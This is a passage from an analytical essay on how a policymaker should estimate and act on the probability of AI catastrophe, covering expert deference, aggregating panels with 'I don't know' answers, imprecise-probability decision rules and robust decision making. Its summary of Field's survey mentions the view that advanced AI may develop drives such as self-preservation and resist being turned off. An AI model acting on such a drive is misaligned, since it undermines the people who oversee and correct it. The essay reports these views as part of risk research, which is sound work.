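The calculation works only if experts are more likely to say "I don't know" when their field has no strong grounds. But a researcher with strong grounds for alarm might say it too, to protect his job or avoid causing panic. If such researchers said it 70% of the time, as often as people with no strong grounds, the pessimist would stay at about 55% and the optimist would rise to 6.6% instead of 4.5%. If experts gave this answer equally often in all three conditions, hearing it should not change anyone's estimate.

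A different error is to treat repeated opinions as independent evidence. If "nobody knows" has become the respectable thing to say, ten researchers who picked it up from Hinton provide little more evidence than Hinton alone. The pessimist fell to 18% because the two experts had reached their answers separately. If one was repeating the other, she should have stayed at 39% and bought Measure B. The LessWrong post *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation* describes the same mistake with credences. If one person has already adjusted his credence to account for everyone else's, averaging it with theirs counts their reasoning twice.

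It also matters whom the official asks, because an engineer who has never studied the question will say "I don't know" whatever researchers have found. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers about ideas from AI safety research. Of these, 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", which refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on.

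"I don't know" is also evidence about the speaker. Skipper proposes in *The Humility Heuristic* that people worth trusting admit what they don't know. That is a reason to take Hinton's firmer statements more seriously, such as his remark that it would be silly to say 1%. But the heuristic is less useful when the admission has no downside for the speaker, and an expert who wants to avoid an argument about AI can say "I don't know" as easily as an honest one.

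### Deferring to an expert who gives a number

Many philosophers think that a listener should simply adopt an expert's probability. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, calls this a popular view of how to respond to ideal experts, but warns that the usual Bayesian model of it has problems, especially when the listener isn't ideal. Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, separates two versions:

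- *Local deference*: if the expert's probability for a claim is 10%, yours should be 10%.
- *Global deference*: if you learn all the expert's probabilities, yours should match them.

Haim Gaifman showed in 1988 that the local and global versions can lead to different conclusions. Gallow proves that, in a good sense, they do so only in cases like Gaifman's example. An official who knows only an expert's p(doom) can therefore usually follow the local version without considering the expert's other opinions.

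But she shouldn't copy him if she knows something relevant that he doesn't. Suppose he says 10% without knowing that the government has just adopted Measure A. She should ask what he would say if he knew, which might be 9%.

Copying also fails when experts doubt their own expertise, as Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) show in *Deference Done Better*. Suppose an expert is only 70% sure that her opinions are the best informed. A listener who supposes that they are is, under that supposition, 100% sure of it, so he can't adopt all of her opinions, including that 70%. Elga and others have defended adopting instead the opinions she would have if she learned that hers were the best informed.

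Dorst's team argue that the repair is too weak. In their counterexample, an expert considers two possibilities and always gives 80% probability to the false one. If she learned that her opinions were the expert ones, she could work out which possibility was true. A listener who thinks the two equally likely can therefore satisfy the repaired principle while knowing that the expert will lose every bet she makes on them.

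They propose a different test, that you defer to an expert if you would rather use her probabilities than your own for any decision. They prove that this is equivalent to a principle they call *Total Trust*. For a single claim, it implies:

your probability, given that the expert's is at least t, ≥ t

If an official trusts Hubinger in this way and learns only that he puts the probability of catastrophe above 10%, her own probability should be at least 10%. She doesn't have to guess his exact number or assume that he is certain of his own judgement. The same holds for upper limits. This is useful because AI experts often give limits instead of exact figures.

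Few officials would let Hubinger make every decision for them. *Local trust*, another LessWrong post, describes an expert who is overconfident when she says 75% but still makes better decisions on the matter than the listener would. For Measures A and B, an expert's figure only needs to be on the right side of 1% and 20%, respectively. An official who suspects that Hubinger's figures are three times too high can still rely on him for Measure A, because a third of "more than 10%" is more than 3%. She can't rely on him for Measure B if he says 30%, because a third of that is only 10%.

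### Deferring to a range or to no credence

Molinari's *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences* (2024) extends principles for deferring to experts to cover experts who hold a range of probabilities. *Identity Reflection* requires the listener to adopt the expert's whole set of probabilities. *Subset Reflection* requires her to accept every judgement that the set supports, but lets her be more definite than the expert.

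Molinari illustrates the difference between Subset Reflection and Identity Reflection with Lucy, who reads only newspapers biased towards the Democrats. If the polls strongly favour the Democrats, the papers report them and Lucy is 90% confident that the party will win the election. Otherwise the papers don't mention the polls, and she gives a probability range of 1% to 99%. Martha and Stewart both learn that Lucy has this range. Martha adopts it too, while Stewart settles on 50%. Both satisfy Subset Reflection, but only Martha satisfies Identity Reflection.

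Lucy's range of 1% to 99% is also the one Hinton gave CBS. Subset Reflection would let an official put the probability of catastrophe at 2%, 50% or 95% and still count as deferring to Hinton. She would have to adopt his whole range under Identity Reflection, even if she had evidence that he lacked. Molinari allows that Stewart may have more evidence than Lucy, or may be more willing to commit himself when evidence is scarce.

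Stewart also learns something from Lucy's ignorance. In Molinari's figures, he starts with a 70% probability that the Democrats will win and lowers it to 50% when he hears that Lucy has no idea. He knows her newspapers would have reported good polls for the Democrats, so he infers that there probably weren't any. Similarly, the pessimist lowered her estimate because an expert would probably have known of strong grounds for alarm.

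Some experts have no credence at all, or a range from 0 to 100%. In these cases, Subset Reflection permits the official to hold any opinion, while Identity Reflection would require her to give up her own. Neither gives her a usable probability, so she has to treat the expert's answer as evidence and estimate how likely he was to give it in each possible state of the field.

### Averaging a panel when some members don't answer

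Suppose an official asks ten experts for the probability of catastrophe. Four say 1%, three say 10%, one says 50% and two say they don't know. The average of the eight numbers is 10.5%. If she counts the two agnostics as 50%, the average rises to 18.4%, although an agnostic's credence may be far from 50%. If she drops them, she assumes that their average would also have been 10.5%. Under Dempster's rule, an expert who reports pure ignorance likewise has no effect on the result.

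The economist Charles Manski, who co-wrote the dementia survey discussed earlier, is known for a method that assumes nothing about missing answers. The official first sets both to 0, then sets both to 100%:

lowest mean = (4 × 1% + 3 × 10% + 50% + 0) / 10 = 8.4%

highest mean = (4 × 1% + 3 × 10% + 50% + 200%) / 10 = 28.4%

Measure A is worth buying throughout this range, but B is worth buying only if the two agnostics' figures average more than 58%, which is a strange view to attribute to people who say they don't know. Follow-up questions could settle whether to buy B. If both agnostics accepted the invented researcher's range of 2% to 40%, the panel's mean would be between 8.8% and 16.4%, and the official could reject B.

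She could also use the two answers as evidence about the other eight. They make strong grounds for either safety or danger less likely, which is a reason to give less weight to both the people who said 1% and the person who said 50%. If she halves the weight of all five, the mean hardly changes, at 10.4%, because the two adjustments nearly cancel out.

The result depends more on how she combines the numbers:

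| Method | Agnostics dropped | Agnostics counted as 50% | Limits if nothing is assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.5% | 18.4% | 8.4% to 28.4% |
| Median | 5.5% | 10% | 1% to 10% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 4.2% | 7.6% | 0 to 100% |

The median describes a typical member of the panel, and missing answers can't move it far. But it doesn't depend on how high the highest answers are. If the person who said 50% had said 90%, the mean would rise to 15.5% and the median wouldn't change. The survey of AI authors had similar gaps between its medians and means.

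Logarithmic pooling is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If one of the people who said 1% had said one in a million, the pooled figure would fall from 4.2% to 1.4%, close to A's threshold. An answer of exactly zero would reduce it to zero unless someone else said 100%. The mean is the best choice for an official who thinks each of the eight is equally likely to have the right figure, since her probability is then the average of theirs. She should still report the median, because the single answer of 50% accounts for more than half of the mean.

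Experts may also leave part of their probability unassigned. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) considers two influenza specialists whose credences in a claim and its denial don't add up to 1. An analyst can correct each specialist's figures and then combine them, or combine first and then correct. The order could matter for Measure B. Suppose one expert assigns 10% to catastrophe and 60% to its absence, and another assigns 25% and 75%. Rescaling the first expert's figures to total 100% and then averaging gives a 19.6% probability of catastrophe, while averaging first and then rescaling gives 20.6%.

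### Why extremizing is unsafe here

Some forecasters *extremize* a pooled probability, which means pushing it further from 50%. The usual justification is that each person has different evidence and is more cautious than she would be if she had all of it. One method is to square the pooled odds. For the panel of ten, with the agnostics dropped, this would reduce the mean from 10.5% to 1.4% and the logarithmic pool from 4.2% to 0.2%, which is too low to justify even Measure A.

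AI experts share most of their evidence, so there is little separate evidence to combine. Forecasters normally decide how far to extremize by comparing past forecasts with what happened, but human extinction offers no past outcomes to compare. Extremizing can even move the probability in the wrong direction. Suppose two experts each started at 1%, and separate pieces of evidence raised each of them to 10%. Each piece multiplied the odds by 11, so together they multiply the odds by 121, which gives 55%. Extremizing the 10% by squaring its odds instead lowers it to 1.2%.

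### Two panels that required numbers

In the 2022 tournament mentioned earlier, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments and revised their forecasts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the tournament's estimate of a roughly 3% chance of extinction from AI this century, which was the AI experts' median. That figure and the superforecasters' much lower one both come from people willing to give a number, so they don't show how many others would have said that nobody knows.

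The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people from opposite sides of the debate to find out why they disagreed. By the end, the median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement, but they expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap.

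The groups were closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon serious harm could come and what form it would take. A 10% mean of the two groups' forecasts for 2100 would match almost nobody's view in the study. It is still a reasonable figure for an official who can't tell which group is right, but she should record that the panel was split, because the estimate depends much more on whom she trusts than it would if everyone had said 10%.

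### Field's survey

Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that about a tenth replied. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale and did not give probabilities, so the results can't be compared with either threshold. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those opinions are compatible, since someone who thinks the risk is 2% may be concerned about it and still think Hinton exaggerates.

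The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people can always turn it off. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. People who knew less about safety research were more likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

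Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them, but the evidence is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who find the danger implausible may also have less reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme in which Field took part. Short readings about AI risk also hardly changed anyone's mind.

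Respondents could choose the middle of the scale because they had no opinion or because they had weighed strong arguments on both sides. Twenty-two percent were neutral on whether some AI systems may deserve moral concern, and we can't tell from the scale which of them had thought about it. The results also exclude people who chose not to reply, and Field notes that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to take part.

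### The Delphi study of 272 experts

A *Delphi study* questions experts anonymously over several rounds, showing them the group's answers and reasons in between. Saeri and colleagues ran theirs from September to November 2025 and asked about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. For each one, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Without additional measures against AI risks, the mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24:

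| Risk | Existing practices | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |

An official can't compare 21.5% with Measure B's threshold, because "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. If such an event caused a loss of 10 units instead of 1,000, a measure that prevented a tenth of the loss would save at most 1 unit. Measure A would then break even only if the event were certain, and B would never be worth buying. Saeri's team point out that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

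The experts could answer "don't know" when rating who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for addressing it. The paper describes no such option for rating the severity of harm. Someone with no idea might divide the points equally, which would give catastrophe 20%. If three in ten experts did that and the rest said 5%, the mean would be 9.5%, almost twice the estimate of those who had an opinion. There is some evidence that uncertainty affected the ratings. Several experts explained that their answers about the welfare of AI systems reflected confusion about the question, not a judgement about the risk, and Saeri's team left that topic out of their main figures.

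The researchers excluded one kind of "I don't know" by having experts rate the severity only of risks they said they knew about. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Restricting the raters should improve the answers, but it may also raise the severity ratings, because people often specialise in the dangers that worry them. Seeing the group's answers between rounds can also correct misunderstandings, though it makes the final answers less independent. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

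Many more never started the survey. The team could track 826 invitations, and 163 of those people completed it. Suppose those 163 had given a mean probability of 10% for the catastrophe that Measures A and B address. Manski's limits for the mean across all 826 people would be 2% and 82%. That would justify A whatever the other 663 thought, but to reject B, an official would have to assume that their mean was less than about 22%.

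## Deciding when the range falls on both sides of the threshold

The invented researcher's range of 2% to 40% justifies Measure A but doesn't settle whether to buy Measure B, which is worth buying only above 20%. More questions or more experts might narrow the range, but an official may have to decide first. Without B, the expected loss is between 20 and 400 units. With B, it is between 38 and 380, including B's cost of 20 units. Buying B therefore loses 18 units if the right figure is 2% and gains 20 if it is 40%.

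### Rules that allow either choice

Decision theorists agree that an option should be rejected if another does better whatever the facts turn out to be. This rule can't settle whether to choose B, which is better at one end of the range and worse at the other. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls choosing among the options that survive this test the "fundamentally hard part" of deciding under uncertainty.

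Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the main rules for choosing with a set of probabilities. Three of them can leave several options open:

- *E-admissibility* permits an option if it is the best one at some probability in the range.
- *Maximality* permits an option unless a single alternative beats it at every probability in the range.
- *Interval dominance* permits an option unless its best expected result is worse than an alternative's worst.

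Buying B is best at 30% and rejecting it is best at 10%, so E-admissibility permits both. Maximality does too, because the two rules always agree when there are only two options.

Maximality and E-admissibility can disagree when there is a third option. Suppose someone proposes a smaller version of B that costs 10.5 units and prevents a twentieth of the loss. It is worse than doing nothing when the probability is below 21%, and worse than B when it is above 19%, so it is never the best choice and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits it because neither alternative beats it across the whole range. E-admissibility seems right here, because tossing a coin to choose between B and doing nothing also prevents a twentieth of the loss on average but costs only 10 units on average, so it beats the smaller version at every probability. Troffaes makes the same objection to maximality with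 a different example.

Interval dominance is too weak to be very useful. The expected loss is between 19 and 361 units with Measure A, and between 20 and 400 without it. Because these intervals overlap, an official following the rule could decline A, even though A is better at every probability the researcher accepts.

The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that ranges paralyse people by leaving them unable to compare their options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is "not a bug, it's a feature", since ranges were adopted partly to represent people who can't say which option is better. That is a fair defence of the range as a description of the researcher's opinion. But the official still has to decide whether to buy B, and E-admissibility permits either choice.

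### Rules that pick one option

Other rules nearly always give a single answer. *Maximin expected value*, which Troffaes calls Γ-maximin, compares the options by their highest possible expected loss. This is 380 units with B and 400 without it, so under this rule the official should buy B. *Maximax* compares them by their lowest possible expected loss, which is 38 units with B and 20 without it, so under this rule she should reject B.

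*Minimax regret* selects the option whose greatest regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option would have done at the same probability. If she buys B, her regret is greatest at 2%, where she is 18 units worse off than if she had done nothing. If she rejects B, it is greatest at 40%, where she misses a gain of 20 units. Under this rule, she should therefore buy B. People sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, but *Coping with Inductive Risk* notes that they give the same choice only in special cases.

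*Hurwicz's rule*, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the worst and best ends. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) gives a modern version, in which α is the weight on the worst end:

value = α × (worst expected value) + (1 − α) × (best expected value)

The official should buy B if α is more than about 0.47. She could also replace the range with a single number, either its midpoint or its geometric mean (the square root of 2% × 40%).

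| Rule | What it compares | Measure B | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility, maximality | All probabilities in the range | Either | None |
| Maximin expected value | Loss of 380 with B, 400 without | Buy | 40% |
| Maximax | Loss of 38 with B, 20 without | Reject | 2% |
| Minimax regret | Regret of 18 with B, 20 without | Buy | 21% |
| Hurwicz | Weighted average of the two ends | Buy if α is above 0.47 | 2% + α × 38% |
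| Midpoint | Saving of 21, cost of 20 | Buy | 21% |
| Geometric mean | Saving of 9, cost of 20 | Reject | 9% |

The last column shows that, in this decision, every rule that picks one option is equivalent to choosing a probability from the range. The researcher refused to choose one, and an official who adopts maximin in effect chooses 40% for him. As with the rules for ignorance, supporters and opponents of B can each pick the rule that suits them, and the choice of rule then determines the decision, as the missing probability would have.

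Even a rule that seems neutral can give an answer that changes once another measure is adopted. Every rule in the table recommends Measure A, and once A is in place, B has less loss left to prevent. B's net effect then ranges from a loss of 18.2 units to a gain of 16. Minimax regret and the midpoint both switch to rejecting B, while maximin still recommends it.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's argument for maximin

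The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave maximin its best-known foundation in 1989. They listed conditions on a person's choices and proved that anyone whose choices meet them acts as if she had a set of probabilities and valued each option at its lowest expected value across the set.

The distinctive condition in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory is about hedging. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and someone is indifferent between a $100 prize for drawing red and a $100 prize for drawing black. If she tosses a fair coin to choose her colour, her chance of winning is 50% whatever is in the urn. The condition requires her to like the coin toss at least as much as either bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler also relax the usual requirement that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which is better, applying it only when the third option's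 outcome is certain.

These conditions are reasonable, but they support using maximin on B less than they seem to. The set in the theorem comes from the person's own choices, so it reflects her caution as well as her beliefs, and it may be much narrower than the range an expert was willing to defend. Someone who would not buy B could satisfy every condition with a set from 5% to 15%.

### Letting the worst end decide

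Under maximin, the bottom of the range doesn't affect the decision on Measure B. The official would buy B whether the range was 2% to 40% or one in a million to 21%. She would also spend more the less the expert knew. If the expert accepted any probability from 0 to 100%, the official would have to buy any measure that prevented a tenth of the loss for less than 100 units.

The answer also depends on which disasters she counts. If delaying AI has a probability somewhere between 0 and 5% of causing a separate loss of 1,000 units, perhaps from a pandemic that better AI would have stopped, the expected loss with B could reach 430 units. That is more than the 400 without it, so she would reject B under maximin.

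The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has spent years studying whether regulators should use maximin. His *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) uses AI as one of its main examples. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, means knowing what could happen without being able to assign probabilities to it. Sunstein calls it "bounded" when the probability lies within known limits, but he considers limits of 1% and 99%, the same as Hinton's, close to having no limits at all. When the limits are narrow enough, he recommends checking whether a regulation is worth its cost throughout the range, as Measure A is.

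For the remaining cases, Sunstein starts from the philosopher John Rawls's view that maximin makes sense under three conditions: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains above what maximin guarantees, and the alternatives could end in outcomes she can hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein objects that the second condition makes the principle nearly trivial, since everyone would pay a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe. He adds that this condition fails for AI, where eliminating the worst cases would mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He also argues that a society facing many possible catastrophes could spend so much on eliminating even one that it might have nothing left to address very bad outcomes that were 90% likely.

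Economists often add that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes that the chooser has probabilities and is ignoring them. He allows that it has some force when the uncertainty is bounded and every probability in the range is small. It also has some force when the range is 2% to 40%, because under maximin the official would buy B even if the researcher's reasons for 40% were much weaker than his reasons for 5%.

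Sunstein's version of maximin compares outcomes, because expected losses can't be calculated without probabilities. This can reverse the decision on B. If B makes a catastrophe less likely but no milder, the worst outcome with B is a catastrophe plus the cost of B, or 1,020 units, compared with 1,000 without B. An official following maximin would then reject B, along with every other measure that only lowers the probability. If B instead makes any catastrophe a tenth smaller, the worst outcome with B is 920 units, and the official would choose it. An official who invokes "the worst case" therefore has to say whether B reduces the probability of a catastrophe or its severity.

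In *Maximin*, an earlier article, Sunstein (2020) called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, with exceptions. According to the 2024 article, the rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, neither option offers much larger gains, and following the rule doesn't sacrifice a great deal. B could meet the last condition, since it loses at most 20 units, but it leaves nine tenths of the danger in place. Sunstein nevertheless concludes that when waiting is imprudent, strong protective measures against unknown probabilities of genuine catastrophe are reasonable, and that if we take too many precautions, "so be it". This is hard to reconcile with his warning about the benefits lost by taking too many precautions.

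### Using more than the two ends

The *smooth ambiguity model*, published in 2005 by Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, takes account of how plausible each probability in the range is. As *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) describes it, the model has a second-order probability, which is spread over the candidate probabilities, and a function for the person's attitude to that uncertainty. In symbols, with weights w on the candidates:

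value = w₁ × φ(expected value at p₁) + w₂ × φ(expected value at p₂) + …

If φ is a straight line, this gives the same choices as averaging the probabilities. If φ curves so that large expected losses get more than proportional weight, the person is averse to ambiguity, as many people are.

Suppose the official gives 2% a weight of 0.6 and 40% a weight of 0.4. The average probability is 17.2%, so she rejects B if she averages the expected losses without squaring them. If she squares each expected loss first, the average is about 64,200 without B and 58,600 with it, so she buys B. Squaring lowers the weight that 40% needs to justify B from more than 0.47 to just over 0.06.

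The model avoids maximin's total neglect of the low end, but the official needs two more inputs. The first is a set of weights showing how much the researcher favours each number in his range, which he can't supply because he said he favours none of them. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* prefers the Hurwicz-style formula for this reason, since it needs only the range and α.

Brian Hill's confidence-based rule is easier for the expert, who gives several nested ranges instead of weights and says how confident he is in each. The official then chooses a range according to the stakes. A more important decision requires more confidence and therefore a wider range. Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed a somewhat similar rule earlier. As Elga describes it, people discard the probabilities they consider too unreliable and apply maximin to the rest.

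Say the researcher is fairly confident in 8% to 15%, and very confident only in 2% to 40%. A trial of B at a hundredth of the scale would cost 0.2 units and prevent a thousandth of the loss, so it has the same 20% threshold. If the official treats the trial as a low-stakes decision, she uses 8% to 15% and rejects it. For the full measure she uses 2% to 40%, and if she combines Hill's rule with maximin, she adopts it. The basic idea matches how careful people behave, since they will act on a hunch when the stakes are low, though it is odd to reject a small trial of a policy and accept the same policy at a hundred times the scale. Hill's rule also explains why "10% to 20%, a wild guess" and "1% to 99%" can both be honest answers from Hinton. The official should use the first for small decisions and the second for large ones.

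### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule for ranges is acceptable, and so that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities. Suppose someone's probability for rain tomorrow is the range 10% to 80%. She knows that she will be offered two bets, one straight after the other, and that her opinion about the rain won't change in between:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
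| Second bet | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

Someone with an exact probability takes the first bet if that probability is below 60% and the second if it is above 40%. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so she never refuses both. But a range of 10% to 80% includes values below 40% and above 60%, so under E-admissibility each bet is optional. Someone with that range may turn down both, although taking both would have earned her $5 for certain.

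A government could make the same mistake. It might refuse to pay for a safety programme because AI may turn out to be safe, then refuse to build data centres because AI may turn out to be dangerous, even though paying for the programme and building the data centres would together have left it better off either way.

The midpoint rule would prevent this by having her bet as if the chance of rain were 45%. Elga replies that if the evidence is too thin to justify a belief of exactly 45%, it is also too thin to require her to value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45. Sarah Moss pointed out another defect, which is that someone who follows the rule doesn't always bet like a person with exact probabilities. The researcher's three steps show why, since the product of their midpoints isn't the midpoint of his overall range.

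Defenders of ranges can instead say that refusing the first bet affects how she should treat the second. On one proposal, refusing the first bet narrows her range to 60% to 80%, so she accepts the second. Elga objects that a person who puts on a raincoat would then have to become more confident of rain without new evidence. On another proposal, she makes a plan when she refuses the first bet and sticks to it. A third proposal evaluates the two bets as a package, so she may refuse either one but not both.

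Elga answers the last two with Sally, who cares only about money. He compares a situation where she is offered the second bet after refusing the first with one where she was never offered the first. The second bet has the same possible payoffs in both situations, and her opinion about the rain is the same, so Elga thinks that refusing it can't be irrational in one and rational in the other.

This is a good objection to some theories of rationality, but it has less force for governments. Sally loses nothing by breaking a plan, whereas a ministry that abandons a published budget loses money and trust. A ministry can also choose a plan for both bets before it decides on either one. Every member of the imaginary committee that represents the ministry's range of probabilities prefers taking both bets to taking neither, so maximality rules out refusing both if the ministry compares complete plans.

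The argument also fails against maximin if the person thinks ahead, as Elga (2012) concedes to Sahlin and Paul Weirich in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. The person can foresee that if she accepts the first bet, she will accept the second, because the pair guarantees $5. If she refuses the first, she will also refuse the second, because on its own it could have an expected loss. She is therefore choosing between $5 and nothing. Chandler also argues that some rules for ranges satisfy a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if no good decision rule existed, that would not show that ranges misdescribe belief.

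### Preferring not to know

A person who follows maximin and plans ahead may pay to avoid information. Suppose she can win $15 if a fair coin lands heads and lose $10 if it lands tails. The expected gain is $2.50, so she would accept the bet. Before she does, a friend offers to tell her whether the coin "matches" some claim she knows nothing about, so her probability range for the claim is 0 to 100%. The coin matches if it lands heads and the claim is true, or if it lands tails and the claim is false.

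If she hears that they match, heads becomes exactly as likely as the claim, so her range for heads widens to 0 to 100% and she refuses the bet under maximin. The same happens if she hears that they don't match. She knows in advance that either answer will lead her to refuse a bet worth $2.50, so she would pay up to that amount to keep her friend quiet. Philosophers call this widening of a range *dilation*. With exact probabilities, by contrast, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

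The example also shows *dynamic inconsistency*, which means planning to do one thing and later preferring another although nothing unexpected has happened. Beforehand, she would like to commit to taking the bet whatever her friend says, but afterwards she wants to refuse it. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) traces the inconsistency to letting a person use one probability today and an unrelated one tomorrow. The technical remedy, *rectangularity*, requires the set to contain every combination of today's probabilities with tomorrow's. This would make her consistent, but only by widening her range for heads to 0 to 100% from the start, even though the coin is fair.

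Most safety research gives us direct information about the danger, unlike the friend's offer. But an official who uses maximin should check that she isn't rejecting a study merely because its results could widen her range.

### Where a range should lead to different actions

Someone with this range can fairly be compared with someone whose probability is exactly 21%, the midpoint, and resilient, like the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn whose contents are known. Both are uncertain about catastrophe and might buy B, but they should act differently in four ways.

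**Gathering information.** Research is worth nothing for this decision if it can't change the firm 21%, but it is worth paying for if it could show that the right figure is near one end of the researcher's range. Someone who thinks 2% and 40% are equally likely to be right also has a probability of 21%, and she should pay up to 9 units to find out which is right. Without the answer, she buys B for an expected gain of 1 unit. With it, she has an even chance of gaining 20 units and otherwise loses nothing, so her expected gain is 10 units.

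**Delaying.** Suppose a study costs 1 unit and reveals the right figure, but by the time it finishes B can prevent only 9% of the loss. If the figure is 2%, waiting wastes 1 unit. If it is 40%, the official buys B late and gains 15 units instead of 20. Her largest regret from waiting is 5, compared with 18 from buying now and 20 from rejecting B, so under minimax regret she should wait. Under maximin she should buy now, because at 40% the expected loss is 385 units if she waits and 380 if she buys. The person with the firm 21% should never wait.

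The person with the range can hedge by buying part of B. If costs and benefits shrink in proportion, minimax regret says to buy about 53% of it, which limits regret to 9.5 units at either end of the range. The person with the firm 21% should still buy all of B, since half of it is worth half as much to her. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the general result that when a policy's net benefit could be positive or negative, minimax regret recommends partly adopting it. If the choice is all or nothing, the policy is worth adopting when the net benefits at the two ends add up to more than zero, and for B they add up to 2. Hedging is less attractive for a measure like a treaty, because half a treaty may achieve nothing.

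A small change in cost can decide the choice for the person with the firm 21%, who buys B at 20 units and rejects it at 22. Under E-admissibility, the person with the range may buy or reject B at any cost between 2 and 40 units, so a 1-unit discount within that range doesn't decide her choice. If she adopts a rule that picks one option, she also has a single cost at which she switches, which is 40 units under maximin and 21 under minimax regret.

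The first two differences come from how far the probability could move, so they also apply to anyone whose probability is exact but easily changed. Only hedging and indifference to small changes in cost depend on having a range, and each also depends on the decision rule.

### Robust decision making

*Robust decision making* takes the search for better options further. Robert Lempert and Steven Popper began developing it at the research organisation RAND in the early 1990s, for problems such as climate change and the economies of post-communist Europe. They look for actions that would do a reasonable job "no matter what future comes to pass". In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes using computers to test a strategy against a very large number of possible futures instead of trying to predict one.

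For Measure B, an analyst would vary both the probability of catastrophe and the share of the loss that the measure prevents, and look for the combinations in which it loses money. For example, if it prevented only 4% of the loss, it would lose money even if the probability of catastrophe were 40%. The analyst would then try to design a better measure, such as a delay that begins only if tests find dangerous capabilities.

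The waiting strategy can serve as a first draft, with the tests replacing the study. Suppose the tests give no false alarms but detect a real danger only half the time. If the risk is 40%, the strategy gains 7 units on average, so its largest regret is 13, compared with 18 for buying B now. Its largest regret remains lower as long as the tests catch at least a fifth of real dangers. An official may find it easier to judge whether the tests would catch that many than whether the risk is above 20%.

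The method can also bring in hidden probabilities. The percentage of simulated futures in which B succeeds depends on which futures the analyst chose to simulate, just as equal shares depend on the list of outcomes, so success in 60% of them doesn't mean a 60% chance of success. The simulations may also leave out dangers that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that this is a particular problem with frontier AI, because some of the relevant events can't yet be conceived.

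Climate researchers have used minimax regret to choose a policy when many models are possible. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) works out the best policy under each version of its model, then measures how badly that policy would do if another version were right. In that study, choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret leads to faster cuts in CO2 emissions.

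Recent work on AI mostly uses the general approach without the calculations. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments can't base their policy on one forecast of progress to 2030, and recommends monitoring capabilities, attaching conditions to the use of AI and revising the rules repeatedly. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to act early and then expand their response as conditions change. For Measure B, that could mean passing a law now that permits a delay, paying for the tests, and agreeing in advance which results would start the delay.

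## Updating and scoring the estimate over time

A law that permits a delay if tests find dangerous capabilities is only useful if someone has worked out how much each test result should change the estimate. Two officials may both put a risk at 10%, but if one has years of data and the other has a hunch, the same test result should change the second official's estimate much more.

### Resilience

Keynes wrote in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but that "something seems to have increased in either case" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He called this the weight of the argument. Probabilities with more weight are usually more resilient, meaning that new evidence changes them less.

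*Beta distributions* put numbers on this for events that can happen repeatedly. Beta(a, b) spreads a person's belief over the possible frequencies of an event, as if she remembered a occurrences and b non-occurrences, which needn't be whole numbers. Her probability for the next trial is a / (a + b). After s occurrences in n real trials, it becomes:

(a + s) / (a + b + n)

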